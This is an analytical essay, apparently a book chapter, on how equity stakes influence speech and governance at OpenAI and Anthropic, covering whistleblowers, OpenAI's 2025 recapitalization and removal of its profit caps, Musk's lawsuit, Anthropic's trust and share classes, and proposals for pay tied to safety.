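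An accounting whistleblower can also take documents to a regulator equipped to act on them, and since 2010 American law has offered financial rewards for doing so. Reporting that a safety team lacks computing power brings no similar reward. This might make AI staff less willing to speak than accounting whistleblowers, even if speaking would do less damage to their equity.

OpenAI needed large equity grants to compete for researchers, so their size doesn't suggest that it was trying to buy silence. The exit agreements are much stronger evidence, because in them OpenAI asked departing staff for silence and specified the equity they would lose by refusing.

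### Speaking against a financial interest

On April 11, 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge to let them file a brief in Musk's lawsuit. They accused the company of betraying the mission that had attracted them. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed the request while OpenAI was planning to restructure. Four of the 12, Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders and Carroll Wainwright, had signed the Right to Warn letter by name.

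Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, added a declaration. He said that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew of the exit agreements, and that OpenAI had used its charter as a "smoke screen" to attract idealistic people. OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegations about Altman, but said that its nonprofit would remain and its mission would not change.

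Markov told Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won. His position is almost the opposite of what the superstakeholder argument predicts for someone with a valuable stake.

Markov probably risked much less by joining the brief than the lawsuit could cost him. Suppose a former employee has $3 million of OpenAI equity, a victory for Musk would cut its value by 30 percent, and the brief makes that victory one percentage point more likely. The expected cost of signing is $9,000, which many people would pay to support a cause they care about. Markov had also moved to Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, and any Anthropic equity he owned might have gained value from OpenAI's difficulties.

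None of this makes his criticism insincere. He accused a powerful chief executive of lying, and he did so under his own name while OpenAI might still have had some control over whether he could sell his equity. Few people who cared mainly about the value of their savings would have done that.

In November 2023, Rosie Campbell signed the staff letter that helped bring Altman back and protected the value of OpenAI's equity. In April 2025, she was one of 12 former employees who filed a court brief opposing OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control. If she still had OpenAI equity by then, money could explain why she signed the letter but not why she joined the brief, while her stated concern for the mission could explain both.

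Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. He then warned, in a post with more than 115 million views, that those building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*.

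Coxon still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he kept a financial interest in the industry. But he criticised OpenAI too, saying that both companies were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". A critic trying to help his OpenAI shares would have criticised only Anthropic. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, which made his story less dramatic and is slight evidence that he was candid.

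Two people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with him, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). They had jobs to protect and most likely equity too, since the company was preparing to list its shares. But its chief executive openly discussed the dangers of AI, which presumably made agreeing less risky than it would have been elsewhere.

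### Joshua Achiam's testimony

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified for the company at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. He had joined OpenAI as an intern in 2017 and worked on safety research. He told jurors that OpenAI was deeply committed to safety and its mission, and he praised Altman and Brockman.

Musk's lawyer Alexandra Eynon then asked the witness about his equity. He said it was substantial but that he didn't know the exact value, because it changed with the company's valuation. When she pressed him, he confirmed that it was worth more than $10 million, according to Local News Matters. The American Bazaar also reports a stake of more than $10 million. In live notes from the courtroom, Lopatto and Field (2026) report that he held millions of dollars in shares and had already sold more than $10 million worth. If they are right, he had less of his wealth at risk than the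 other reports suggest.

Eynon's questions showed that Achiam would benefit if jurors believed him, but not that he would have said anything different without the equity. He had worried about safety since before OpenAI first issued equity in 2019. At a staff meeting in February 2018, he told Musk that racing to build AGI was unsafe, and Musk called him a jackass. Colleagues gave him a trophy for it, inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety."

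That story is good evidence that Achiam cared about safety early on and would argue with a powerful person about it. It is much weaker evidence about whether OpenAI was still careful in 2026. He could have remained sincere while his stake, his job and nine years with the same colleagues made him more inclined to trust the company. He may also have stayed because he trusted it, while people who lost confidence left.

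A stake affects how much outsiders can learn from a person's statement, even when the person is honest. Suppose an outsider thinks there is an even chance that a company handles safety well. The table uses invented figures for how often two kinds of speaker would praise it, and the last two columns give the outsider's revised estimate of that chance.

| Speaker | Praises a careful company | Praises a careless company | Estimate after praise | Estimate after criticism |
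|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Large stake | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |

Praise from someone with a large stake is only slightly persuasive to an outsider, because such a person would often praise a careless company too. Criticism from the same person is more persuasive than criticism from someone with nothing to lose. On this reasoning, jurors were right to give Achiam's general praise less weight after hearing about his equity, and Markov's savings made his accusations somewhat more credible. Neither stake could settle whether a particular statement was true. Achiam's presence at the 2018 meeting and Altman's signature on the Aestas agreement matter more for that.

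Critics can have interests too. A former employee may work for a rival, want to justify a decision to leave, or depend on the good opinion of people who worry about AI. An outsider who discounts Achiam's praise because of his equity should similarly discount criticism from people with these interests.

### People who have said nothing

The people who have spoken publicly are a small and unusual group. Most of the 12 in the court brief had worked on safety or AI policy, and their views may not resemble those of people who built products or ran the business. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the staff who had focused on AI's long-term risks left within several months. Only a few of OpenAI's former employees signed the Right to Warn letter.

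The Right to Warn letter came less than two weeks after OpenAI released former employees from their exit agreements, but the overwhelming majority of those it notified made no immediate public comment. If the agreements had been suppressing a lot of criticism, one would expect more of it to have come out then. Some former employees may have had nothing bad to say about the company, but others may have had plenty of criticism and kept quiet because they were still waiting to sell their units.

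## The removal of OpenAI's profit cap in 2025

When OpenAI lifted its profit caps in October 2025, it gave investors and staff a claim on future profits that would otherwise have gone to the nonprofit. Their financial interest in that decision is easier to measure than their interest in a model release or in Altman's return.

### How the plan changed

On December 27, 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares. The PBC would "run and control" the business, while the nonprofit would own some of the shares and hire staff to do charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI (2024) said that in 2019 it had expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI. It said that it now needed far more, and that investors would not provide such sums without conventional equity. It added that the existing structure did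 not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission.

Two state attorneys general could block the plan. Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is legally registered, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. She opened a review in October 2024, after news of the plan came out. Rob Bonta of California supervises charities that hold assets in his state.

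In April 2025 a coalition of academics, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees sent an open letter, Not For Private Gain (2025), to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It asked them to stop the restructuring and preserve the nonprofit's control and the profit caps. The signers included ten former OpenAI employees and the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. The letter argued that OpenAI's mission was for AGI to benefit humanity, whoever built it, so no sale price could make up for losing control of a company that might build it. It compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes.

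OpenAI partly backed down on May 5. The nonprofit would keep control, which OpenAI (2025) attributed to advice from civic leaders and talks with the two attorneys general, but the profit caps would still be removed. In September, OpenAI said the nonprofit's stake in the new company would be worth more than $100 billion.

Jennings and Bonta agreed in late October not to object, and both attached conditions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the main ones. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the PBC's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The agreement with the California Attorney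 General (2025) also requires the Foundation to give at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the PBC's mission or control.

OpenAI completed the recapitalization on October 28. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which the same coalition's organisers published the following month, compares the result with the old structure and the original plan:

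| | 2019 to October 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Management of the whole business | Only what any minority shareholder has | Appoints directors and approves safety and security decisions |
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Profits above the caps | All go to the nonprofit | No caps | No caps, but a right to more shares |
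| AGI, if OpenAI builds it | The nonprofit governs it | No special right | No special right |

The coalition still considered the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but called it a substantial improvement on the first proposal.

### What the investors could withhold

OpenAI promised investors a new structure before it announced one publicly. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* reports that OpenAI would have to repay the money with 9 percent interest if it did not restructure within two years. The repayment would have been about $7.8 billion.

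Other accounts describe the penalty slightly differently. The Peak, citing the New York Times, reported that the investment would turn into debt. According to heise online's *OpenAI receives fresh money from Microsoft, Nvidia & Co*, the investors could ask for their money back or try to negotiate a larger stake. OpenAI confirmed the outline in a court filing that Not For Private Gain quotes. The company told the court that investors in its latest rounds had insisted on terms that freed them from some funding commitments or let them redeem their money with interest if OpenAI failed to "simplify its capital structure".

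*Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), published by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, describes a commitment of up to $40 billion, of which $10 billion would arrive in April 2025. The second payment would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" (the order in which it pays out profits) by the end of the year, or in some circumstances by early 2026. Otherwise, it would be only $10 billion. OpenAI therefore stood to lose up to $20 billion, half of the total, by keeping its old order of payment.

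The 2024 investors had little financial reason to carry out the threat to reclaim their money. thezvi ridicules the idea that people who had invested at a valuation of less than $200 billion would want a refund once the company was worth $500 billion. The investors were due a little over 4 percent of the shares, worth more than $20 billion at the later valuation, before dilution. Few would have swapped that for a refund of $7.8 billion. But the right to a refund could still have helped them bargain for more shares, the alternative that heise online describes.

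SoftBank's condition had more force because it concerned money that OpenAI had not yet received. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year. Its chair, Bret Taylor, later testified that the restructuring was a condition of investments by both SoftBank and Thrive Capital, according to JBizNews' *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises*. TechInformed reports that SoftBank paid the last $22.5 billion on December 26, 2025, which brought its stake to about 11 percent. With money from co-investors, the round came to $41 billion.

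SoftBank's condition concerned who got paid and how much. It did not require OpenAI to end the nonprofit's control, and SoftBank paid in full even though the attorneys general had preserved some of that control. This makes it hard to argue that OpenAI needed the December 2024 plan to raise the money. It also suggests that the investors cared more about the caps than about who appointed the directors, or that they didn't expect the Foundation to use its powers against them often.

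The deadline probably helped the attorneys general as well. OpenAI had to get their consent within months or lose $20 billion, so it had good reason to accept conditions it disliked.

### Who owned OpenAI afterwards

The recapitalization valued OpenAI at about $500 billion. The Foundation received 26 percent of the shares, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft received roughly 27 percent, worth about $135 billion. Current and former employees and the other investors held the remaining 47 percent. OpenAI does not report how much of that employees hold and how much investors hold.

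According to Fortune (2025), besides its shares, Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including any AGI that an independent panel had verified. Under the old contract it had no right to AGI. In return it gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing.

The old profit limits allow an estimate of how much value changed hands. Under them, Microsoft could receive $105 billion, and the other investors and staff about $150 billion between them. If OpenAI had paid out $500 billion on those terms, the nonprofit would have received the remaining $245 billion. With ordinary shares, the same payout would give Microsoft $30 billion more, the other investors and staff $85 billion more, and the nonprofit $115 billion less. Some of the $85 billion would go to people who invested after reporters saw the old terms, so the earlier holders and staff gained less than that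 figure implies.

The Foundation's warrant will give it more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the higher the price is above that level, the more shares it gets. A tenfold rise would value the company at about $5 trillion, or more if OpenAI issues new shares in the meantime. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant could bring. It says only that the Foundation is "positioned to be the single largest long-term beneficiary" of its success. Microsoft holds 27 percent and the Foundation 26, so a couple of additional percentage points would be enough to make the Foundation the largest beneficiary.

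### The nonprofit's claim before and after

How much the nonprofit lost depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns and on whether the caps would have risen by 20 percent a year, as the press had reported. At that rate, the caps would be about 15 times as high after 15 years.

The table compares the old claim with the new one, in billions of dollars. It assumes OpenAI pays out its whole value in the order Kahn's documents set out, nobody else's claims have been added since, and the Foundation's stake stays at 26 percent. The third column assumes the profit limits grew for 15 years before the payout.

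| Company value | Old claim, fixed caps | Old claim, caps growing for 15 years | New claim, 26 percent of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 4 | 52 |
| 500 | 245 | 10 | 130 |
| 5,000 | 4,745 | 1,260 | 1,300 |
| 10,000 | 9,745 | 6,260 | 2,600 plus the warrant |

With fixed caps, the nonprofit does better under the new terms only if OpenAI is worth less than about $345 billion, and it loses enormously if OpenAI becomes as valuable as its founders hoped. With growing caps, the nonprofit does better under the new terms as long as OpenAI is worth less than about $5.1 trillion. Critics who call the exchange a huge loss for the public usually don't mention the growing caps, and neither do its defenders, even though the growing caps are one of their best arguments.

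At $10 trillion, the old claim is larger in either case. The warrant would have to raise the Foundation's share from 26 percent to about 63 percent to match even the smaller figure, and probably no investor would accept that.

The assumptions affect the value of the nonprofit's old claim in different directions. Investors committed about $47.6 billion in the 2024 and 2025 rounds. If they had accepted a cap of five times their money, they could have taken up to $238 billion before the nonprofit received its surplus, which would have made the old claim worth much less. Uncertainty about OpenAI's value made the old claim worth more, as it does an option. If OpenAI had an even chance of being worth $1 trillion or nothing, its average value would be $500 billion. The old claim with fixed caps would then be worth $372 billion on average, while the new one would still be worth $130 billion.

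The nonprofit's old claim was hard to value because it was so sensitive to these assumptions. Its 2 percent of profits below the caps was worth little, so nearly all the value lay in profits above them, which OpenAI might never make. In late 2024, valuation experts couldn't tell Transformer whether the nonprofit was due closer to $1 billion or $100 billion. OpenAI was reportedly planning at the time to give it about $37.5 billion, and later reports mentioned $30 billion. Both figures are far below what the nonprofit eventually received, partly because OpenAI's value had more than tripled by then.

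Nobody outside the negotiations can check whether 26 percent was a fair price for the nonprofit's old claim. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal, but her announcement gives no estimate of what that claim was worth. Bonta's agreement relies on OpenAI's assurance that the terms were financially fair to the nonprofit. OpenAI says independent advisers helped the nonprofit's board, which approved the terms unanimously.

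At the end of 2025, the Foundation valued its shares at $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares, apparently the warrant, at $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The total of $167 billion made the Foundation the largest charity in the United States (Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026)). That total is well short of the $245 billion the nonprofit would have received from a $500 billion payout under the old fixed caps.

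The Not For Private Gain coalition worries that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed, since the Foundation also decides whether a model is safe to release. The danger is real but probably smaller than the coalition suggests. According to its statement, the warrant pays out if the share price rises tenfold at any time within 15 years. According to OpenAI's description, however, the payout depends on the price when the warrant expires in 2040. A rushed release that raised the price in 2027 would therefore do little to increase the payout unless the gain lasted until then.

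### OpenAI's reasons and the critics' replies

OpenAI's main argument was that it needed more capital than investors would provide on capped terms. Its later fundraising is consistent with this argument. In March 2026 it closed a $122 billion round at a valuation of $852 billion, and in November it reportedly raised about $11 billion more at $1.25 trillion, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*. Under the old structure, it had struggled to raise far smaller sums without promising to restructure.

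thezvi accepts that new investors might have refused a cap, but sees no reason in that for lifting the caps on people who had already invested. This is the critics' best point. Microsoft had handed over its $13 billion on terms that limited its profit, and OpenAI didn't need to improve those terms to sell uncapped shares to SoftBank. OpenAI could answer that a company with both kinds of holder would have constant disputes, because people who have reached a cap want safety for their money while the others want growth. That would be a reason to buy out the capped holders at a fair price. It is a weaker reason to give them unlimited shares.

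The exchange could also have been worthwhile for the nonprofit if it helped OpenAI grow larger. The $122 billion round alone would have diluted the Foundation's stake to about 22 percent, worth roughly $280 billion at the November 2026 price. With fixed caps, the nonprofit's old claim would have been worth the same at an OpenAI valuation of about $530 billion. So the exchange made the nonprofit money if the caps would have kept OpenAI below that value, and otherwise lost it money. Investors were already paying prices that implied a $500 billion valuation before the caps were removed, but by then they expected the removal.

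For its second argument, OpenAI told the court that all its significant rivals could offer conventional equity, which appealed to "current and prospective employees who want a stake in the enterprise". Yet OpenAI's staff had sold $6.6 billion of their units earlier in October 2025, at the full $500 billion valuation. Units that sold at that price can't have been much of a handicap in hiring, unless recruits and buyers both expected the recapitalization.

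Altman gave a different reason in his May 2025 letter to staff, writing that the capped-profit structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but did not in a world with many strong AGI companies. Competition does make it less likely that one company will earn enormous profits, but there is also less need to remove high caps if they are unlikely to cost investors much. And as long as such profits remain possible, so does the outcome the caps were meant to prevent. The argument is stronger against low caps, which could limit investors' returns even in a crowded market.

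OpenAI also argued that the nonprofit would be far better funded. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) wrote that the Foundation now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", and announced that it would commit $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. The new stake does let the Foundation raise money sooner, because it can sell shares without waiting for its turn in the old order of payment.

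The OpenAI Foundation has been slow to spend. EconoTimes puts its grants for 2025 at about $41 million, though the recapitalization came late that year. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2026) notes that the Foundation is not legally a foundation, so it has no duty to give away a minimum share of its assets each year. The Chronicle also notes that the Foundation shares all but one of its directors with the company.

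The critics are less unhappy about control. thezvi calls the financial exchange possibly the largest theft in history, but thinks the safety powers matter more than the money if they survive and are used well. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, however, thinks the nonprofit's control is illusory, because it has never imposed its values on the business. That goes too far, since the old board did dismiss Altman in 2023, but the aftermath gives later directors a reason to hesitate.

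### Whose interest prevailed

Staff had a financial interest in removing the caps, but its size depended on when they joined. Suppose three employees each received $2 million of units with a tenfold cap, which limited each employee's total payout to $20 million. The table shows what each grant would be worth at the November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion, ignoring dilution.

| Units priced at | Value without a cap | Gain from removing the cap |
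|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 sale ($27 billion) | $93 million | $73 million |
| 2023–24 sale ($86 billion) | $29 million | $9 million |
| Late 2024 sale ($157 billion) | $16 million | none so far |

If staff had pressed for the cap's removal out of financial interest, the earliest recruits should have pressed hardest. But they may have thought they had little to gain, since the price of their units had already risen as if no cap would ever limit them. OpenAI's court filing mentioned staff as people it might fail to hire or keep, while the explicit threats came from investors.

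The decision belonged to the nonprofit's directors. OpenAI's rules barred its independent directors from holding equity, and Altman, the one executive on the board, said he had none. He also denied reports that he would receive a 7 percent stake in the restructured company. Not For Private Gain questions whether all the independent directors were truly independent, because some had ties to OpenAI through other businesses. Even so, personal enrichment is not the most likely explanation for the directors' decision.

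Hart and Zingales's version of amoral drift doesn't explain the decision either. It depends on people who each think their own choice changes nothing, and OpenAI's board knew its vote would settle the matter. Dependence on outside money explains the vote better. The directors could either keep the nonprofit's claim on extraordinary profits or raise the capital that might make such profits possible. A director who cared only about the mission could have chosen the capital, especially one who believed the world would be worse off if OpenAI fell behind. A director who had simply come to identify with the company would have made the same choice.

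### Brockman's stake and Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued Altman and Brockman, accusing them of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly, and the case went to trial in the spring of 2026. Newsday (2026) reports that Brockman, one of the largest equity holders, valued his stake at nearly $30 billion and testified that he had invested no money of his own in OpenAI.

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned Brockman about a private journal entry from 2017 that read, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Molo asked why Brockman had not given the bulk of his stake to the nonprofit (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026)). Brockman answered that the mission came first.

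The journal is good evidence that he thought about becoming very rich, because he wrote it for himself, long before anyone sued him. OpenAI was still a nonprofit in 2017 and had no equity to give, so his stake can't have created the wish. But people can want a billion dollars and also want AGI to go well, and the entry doesn't show which he would have chosen if he could have only one. Keeping his stake shows that he values it, but not whether it changed any of his decisions at OpenAI.

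The recapitalization may have been worth a great deal to him, but nobody has published the cap on his units. If he received them when OpenAI was worth $1 billion, with a cap of 100 times their value, and later share issues halved his percentage, his limit would have been about $7 billion. Removing it would have been worth more than $20 billion to him by the time he testified. He had left the board in 2023, so he had no vote on the exchange, though he may have influenced it as president.

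AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that a nine-person jury deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had waited too long to sue. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims on May 18. Because the verdict depended on when Musk had filed, the court never decided whether greed or devotion to the mission had motivated Brockman.

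Musk was asking for damages that would go to OpenAI's charitable arm, and for Altman's removal from the board. His motives were also open to question. He owned a competing AI company and had bid $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets, which OpenAI's lawyers cited as a sign that he cared more about competition than charity.

The dismissal left the recapitalization in place. Four days later, according to SmartAsset, OpenAI confidentially filed a draft registration for a stock market listing.

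## Arrangements meant to keep equity from steering decisions

OpenAI no longer has profit caps, so it needs other ways to keep the financial interests of investors and staff from steering its decisions. Anthropic has always needed them, because it never had caps. A company can give sensitive decisions to people who hold no equity, make equity pay less when the company neglects its mission, or change how much equity people hold and when they can sell it.

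### Directors who hold no equity

OpenAI's 2019 rules allowed only a minority of directors to hold a financial stake and barred those directors from voting on decisions where the mission and the limited partners' interests might conflict. A board can apply such rules with little effort and without judging a director's motives, but someone has to decide which votes involve a conflict.

The vote to dismiss Altman shows how hard it can be to keep equity from steering decisions. The vote put the value of every unit at risk, even though it wasn't about payouts, and Sutskever took part while holding $4 billion of vested units. If the board had treated the vote as a conflict of interest, neither he nor Brockman could have voted. The three outside directors would still have outnumbered Altman, though OpenAI's bylaws might have required more than three votes from a board of six.

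The rules also dealt only with the directors' own money, so they were no protection against staff who threatened to leave.

### A chief executive without equity

Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. He later acknowledged a small indirect holding through an old fund of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, and called it insignificant. The statements conflict if "equity" covers any financial interest, though he may have meant only units in his own name.

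A holding like that is probably too small to affect his decisions. Suppose the fund gives him a hundred-thousandth of OpenAI. At the November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion, his share would be worth $12.5 million, and a 10 percent rise would add $1.25 million. Brockman would gain about $3 billion from the same rise.

Altman's interests outside OpenAI may be more important. When OpenAI agreed in 2024 to license content from the discussion site Reddit, he was one of Reddit's largest shareholders. A chief executive with such a stake can profit from what OpenAI buys, regardless of OpenAI's own value. A rule against holding OpenAI equity doesn't cover these stakes, and a broader rule would be hard to apply to someone who has invested in many technology companies.

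There is also little sign that the arrangement made OpenAI more cautious. Someone without equity has little to gain financially from moving fast, but also has no equity to lose if a risky decision fails.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic lets its leaders hold large stakes. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Amodei kept about 237 million shares after the company listed in November 2026, worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. Each of the other six co-founders kept a similar number.

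Anthropic lets the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no stake in the company, choose most of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements meant to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. Anthropic's board appointed the five original trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

The trust's power comes from a special class of stock. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its listing, sets out five classes, which separate votes from money:

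| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| F | A company the seven co-founders organised | 50.1 percent on general matters, including the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

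Only Class A shares were for sale in the listing. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) also traces parts of the design to the New York Times.

The trustees choose directors but don't run the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees cannot dismiss Amodei themselves. If they lost confidence in him, they would have to appoint directors willing to dismiss him.

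The trust was slow to gain a majority on Anthropic's board. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the number of directors it could elect would rise in stages. The terms quoted in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* set the final stage at May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* put the $6 billion milestone in the first half of 2024 and expected the trust to have control by 2025. According to the business ethics professor Kingston, Anthropic did not announce that directors appointed by the trust were in the majority until April 14, 2026. The trust has had this majority for less than eight months, too short a time to show whether the trustees would use it against the company's leaders.

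The directors do not have to be as disinterested as the trustees. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix and Anthropic's lead independent director, has 9,410 shares, worth about $780,000 at the offer price. Financial Express reports that a charitable fund he set up was interested in buying up to $300 million more, and that another director, Christopher Liddell, proposed to buy $3 million. These sums are small for Hastings, a billionaire, but OpenAI's 2019 rules would probably still have counted him as having a financial interest.

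Because the trust controls most board seats, Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. Her stake is about as large as her brother's.

Enforcement is another weak point. A trust normally has beneficiaries who can sue careless trustees, but this one exists to serve a purpose and has no beneficiaries. According to Anthropic's legal advisers, the company can enforce the trust's terms, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough equity for long enough. The superstakeholder chapter points out that these parties might sue trustees who harm the business, but presumably wouldn't sue trustees who allow something dangerous but profitable.

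### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic's 2023 design also let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, which the company's legal advisers called "a kind of failsafe". Anthropic had not disclosed the conditions for such a change, so the forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the concern that stockholders might meet them easily.

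Fortune (2026) reports that Fried and Reiter, who think mission guardians can do too much, consider Anthropic a better model than OpenAI because a supermajority of its investors can end the trust arrangement. Anyone who relies on the trust to resist investors will see this power as its main defect. The power could also have an effect without a vote, because trustees who expect to lose one may choose directors the stockholders will accept.

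The listing changed who holds this power. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees' say in this presumably comes from their Class E stock, which has no financial value but lets them vote on certain limited matters.

If he is right, the people with the most to gain can overrule the disinterested trustees. The founders' shares were worth about $139 billion at the offer price, and many employees probably have most of their wealth in Anthropic. If directors chosen by the trust refused to release a model that would raise the company's value by 10 percent, the founders would together miss out on about $14 billion, and an employee with $4 million of shares would miss out on $400,000. The founders and employees could vote to weaken the trust without having to threaten to resign.

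But on the same reading, the founders need the employees' support, so employees who valued the trust could protect it. A formal vote would also be a better test of what staff want than the OpenAI letter was, at least if the ballot were secret.

The seven founders hold their voting power as a group, with one vote each on how to use the Class F share. A majority normally decides. If they can't agree, the share generally follows the votes of the Class A holders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus. Amodei therefore doesn't control 50.1 percent of the votes by himself.

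CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO* reports that this power lasts only while at least three of the seven keep a minimum number of shares. If fewer than three qualify for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the Class F share without payment. Anthropic's founders therefore have to keep equity to keep control, whereas under OpenAI's 2019 rules a director with equity lost votes.

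Anthropic's rule sensibly prevents founders who have sold all their equity from running a company whose failure would cost them nothing. But a founder who wanted to be free of any financial interest might have to give up influence over safety. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes the filing's description of the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Investors and everyone else have to take that description largely on trust.

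Once the founders' special share is gone, the trust would still elect most directors, and Class A holders would elect the rest. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, but thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The trust's current chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, has a background in global health.

### Pay that depends on safety

The superstakeholder chapter's own proposals would leave equity holders in place but change what they gain. One proposal uses performance share units, which typically give employees a variable number of shares after three years. Employees would receive more shares if the company met its safety goals and avoided accidents, and fewer if it didn't.

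Suppose an engineer is due $1 million of shares, and a referee can halve the award after a bad safety result. A hurried release would raise the share price by 10 percent, adding $100,000 to her award. A bad result would then cut the award by half, or $550,000. On average, she therefore gains from the release unless it raises the chance of a bad result from zero to more than about 18 percent. Few releases are that likely to cause a visible accident. To deter her, the penalty would have to be much harsher, or the referee would have to judge how well the company had tested the model as well as what happened afterwards.

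Safety is hard to measure, so a referee who judges it would have a lot of power over people's pay. A board committee usually sets the terms of executives' pay, but the chapter warns against making a board the referee, since the board might itself drift from the mission. It suggests an outside referee modelled on Anthropic's trust.

Experience with social goals in executive pay is discouraging. Companies have tied chief executives' pay to staff diversity and carbon emissions, and research cited in the chapter found that executives nearly always meet such goals. Easy targets seem a likelier explanation than good performance. An outside referee would have less reason to set easy targets, but would depend on the company's staff for information. If an accident reduced everyone's award, thousands of people would have a reason to keep quiet about it.

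The three-year period is also too short to reveal most rare accidents, though it may be long enough for problems that show up quickly, such as biased outputs or copyright violations. If a shortcut in testing has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a serious accident, about 97 percent of three-year awards would pay out in full, and the referee would have nothing to object to. A company could make staff wait longer for their shares, but according to the chapter, recruits would find this unattractive, and they have other offers.

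The chapter illustrates the problem with a researcher working on a superintelligence that is decades away. Many AI developers now expect dangerous systems much sooner, which would put more of the danger within the three years. Even then, the threat of a smaller award wouldn't add much to anyone's fear of a catastrophe that might kill them, so safety-linked pay is best suited to moderate, visible failures.

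### Loans that depend on the mission

The chapter also considers two kinds of loan that scholars have proposed for companies with social aims. A company that issues a corporate social responsibility bond doesn't have to repay the lenders if it meets agreed goals. "Flexible low yield paper", or FLY paper, is a low-interest loan that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. A company could use the money from these loans to pay staff and suppliers in cash, so that fewer of them would have a claim on its profits. People who still held equity would lose something if the company broke its promise.

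How much shareholders would lose if the company dropped its mission depends on the bonds' terms. Suppose a company's shares are worth $500 billion while it keeps to its mission, and dropping the mission would add $50 billion. If it has issued $20 billion of social responsibility bonds, which it must repay only if it drops the mission, shareholders would still gain $30 billion by dropping it. To deter them, the bonds would have to be at least as large as the gain, which is $50 billion in this example.

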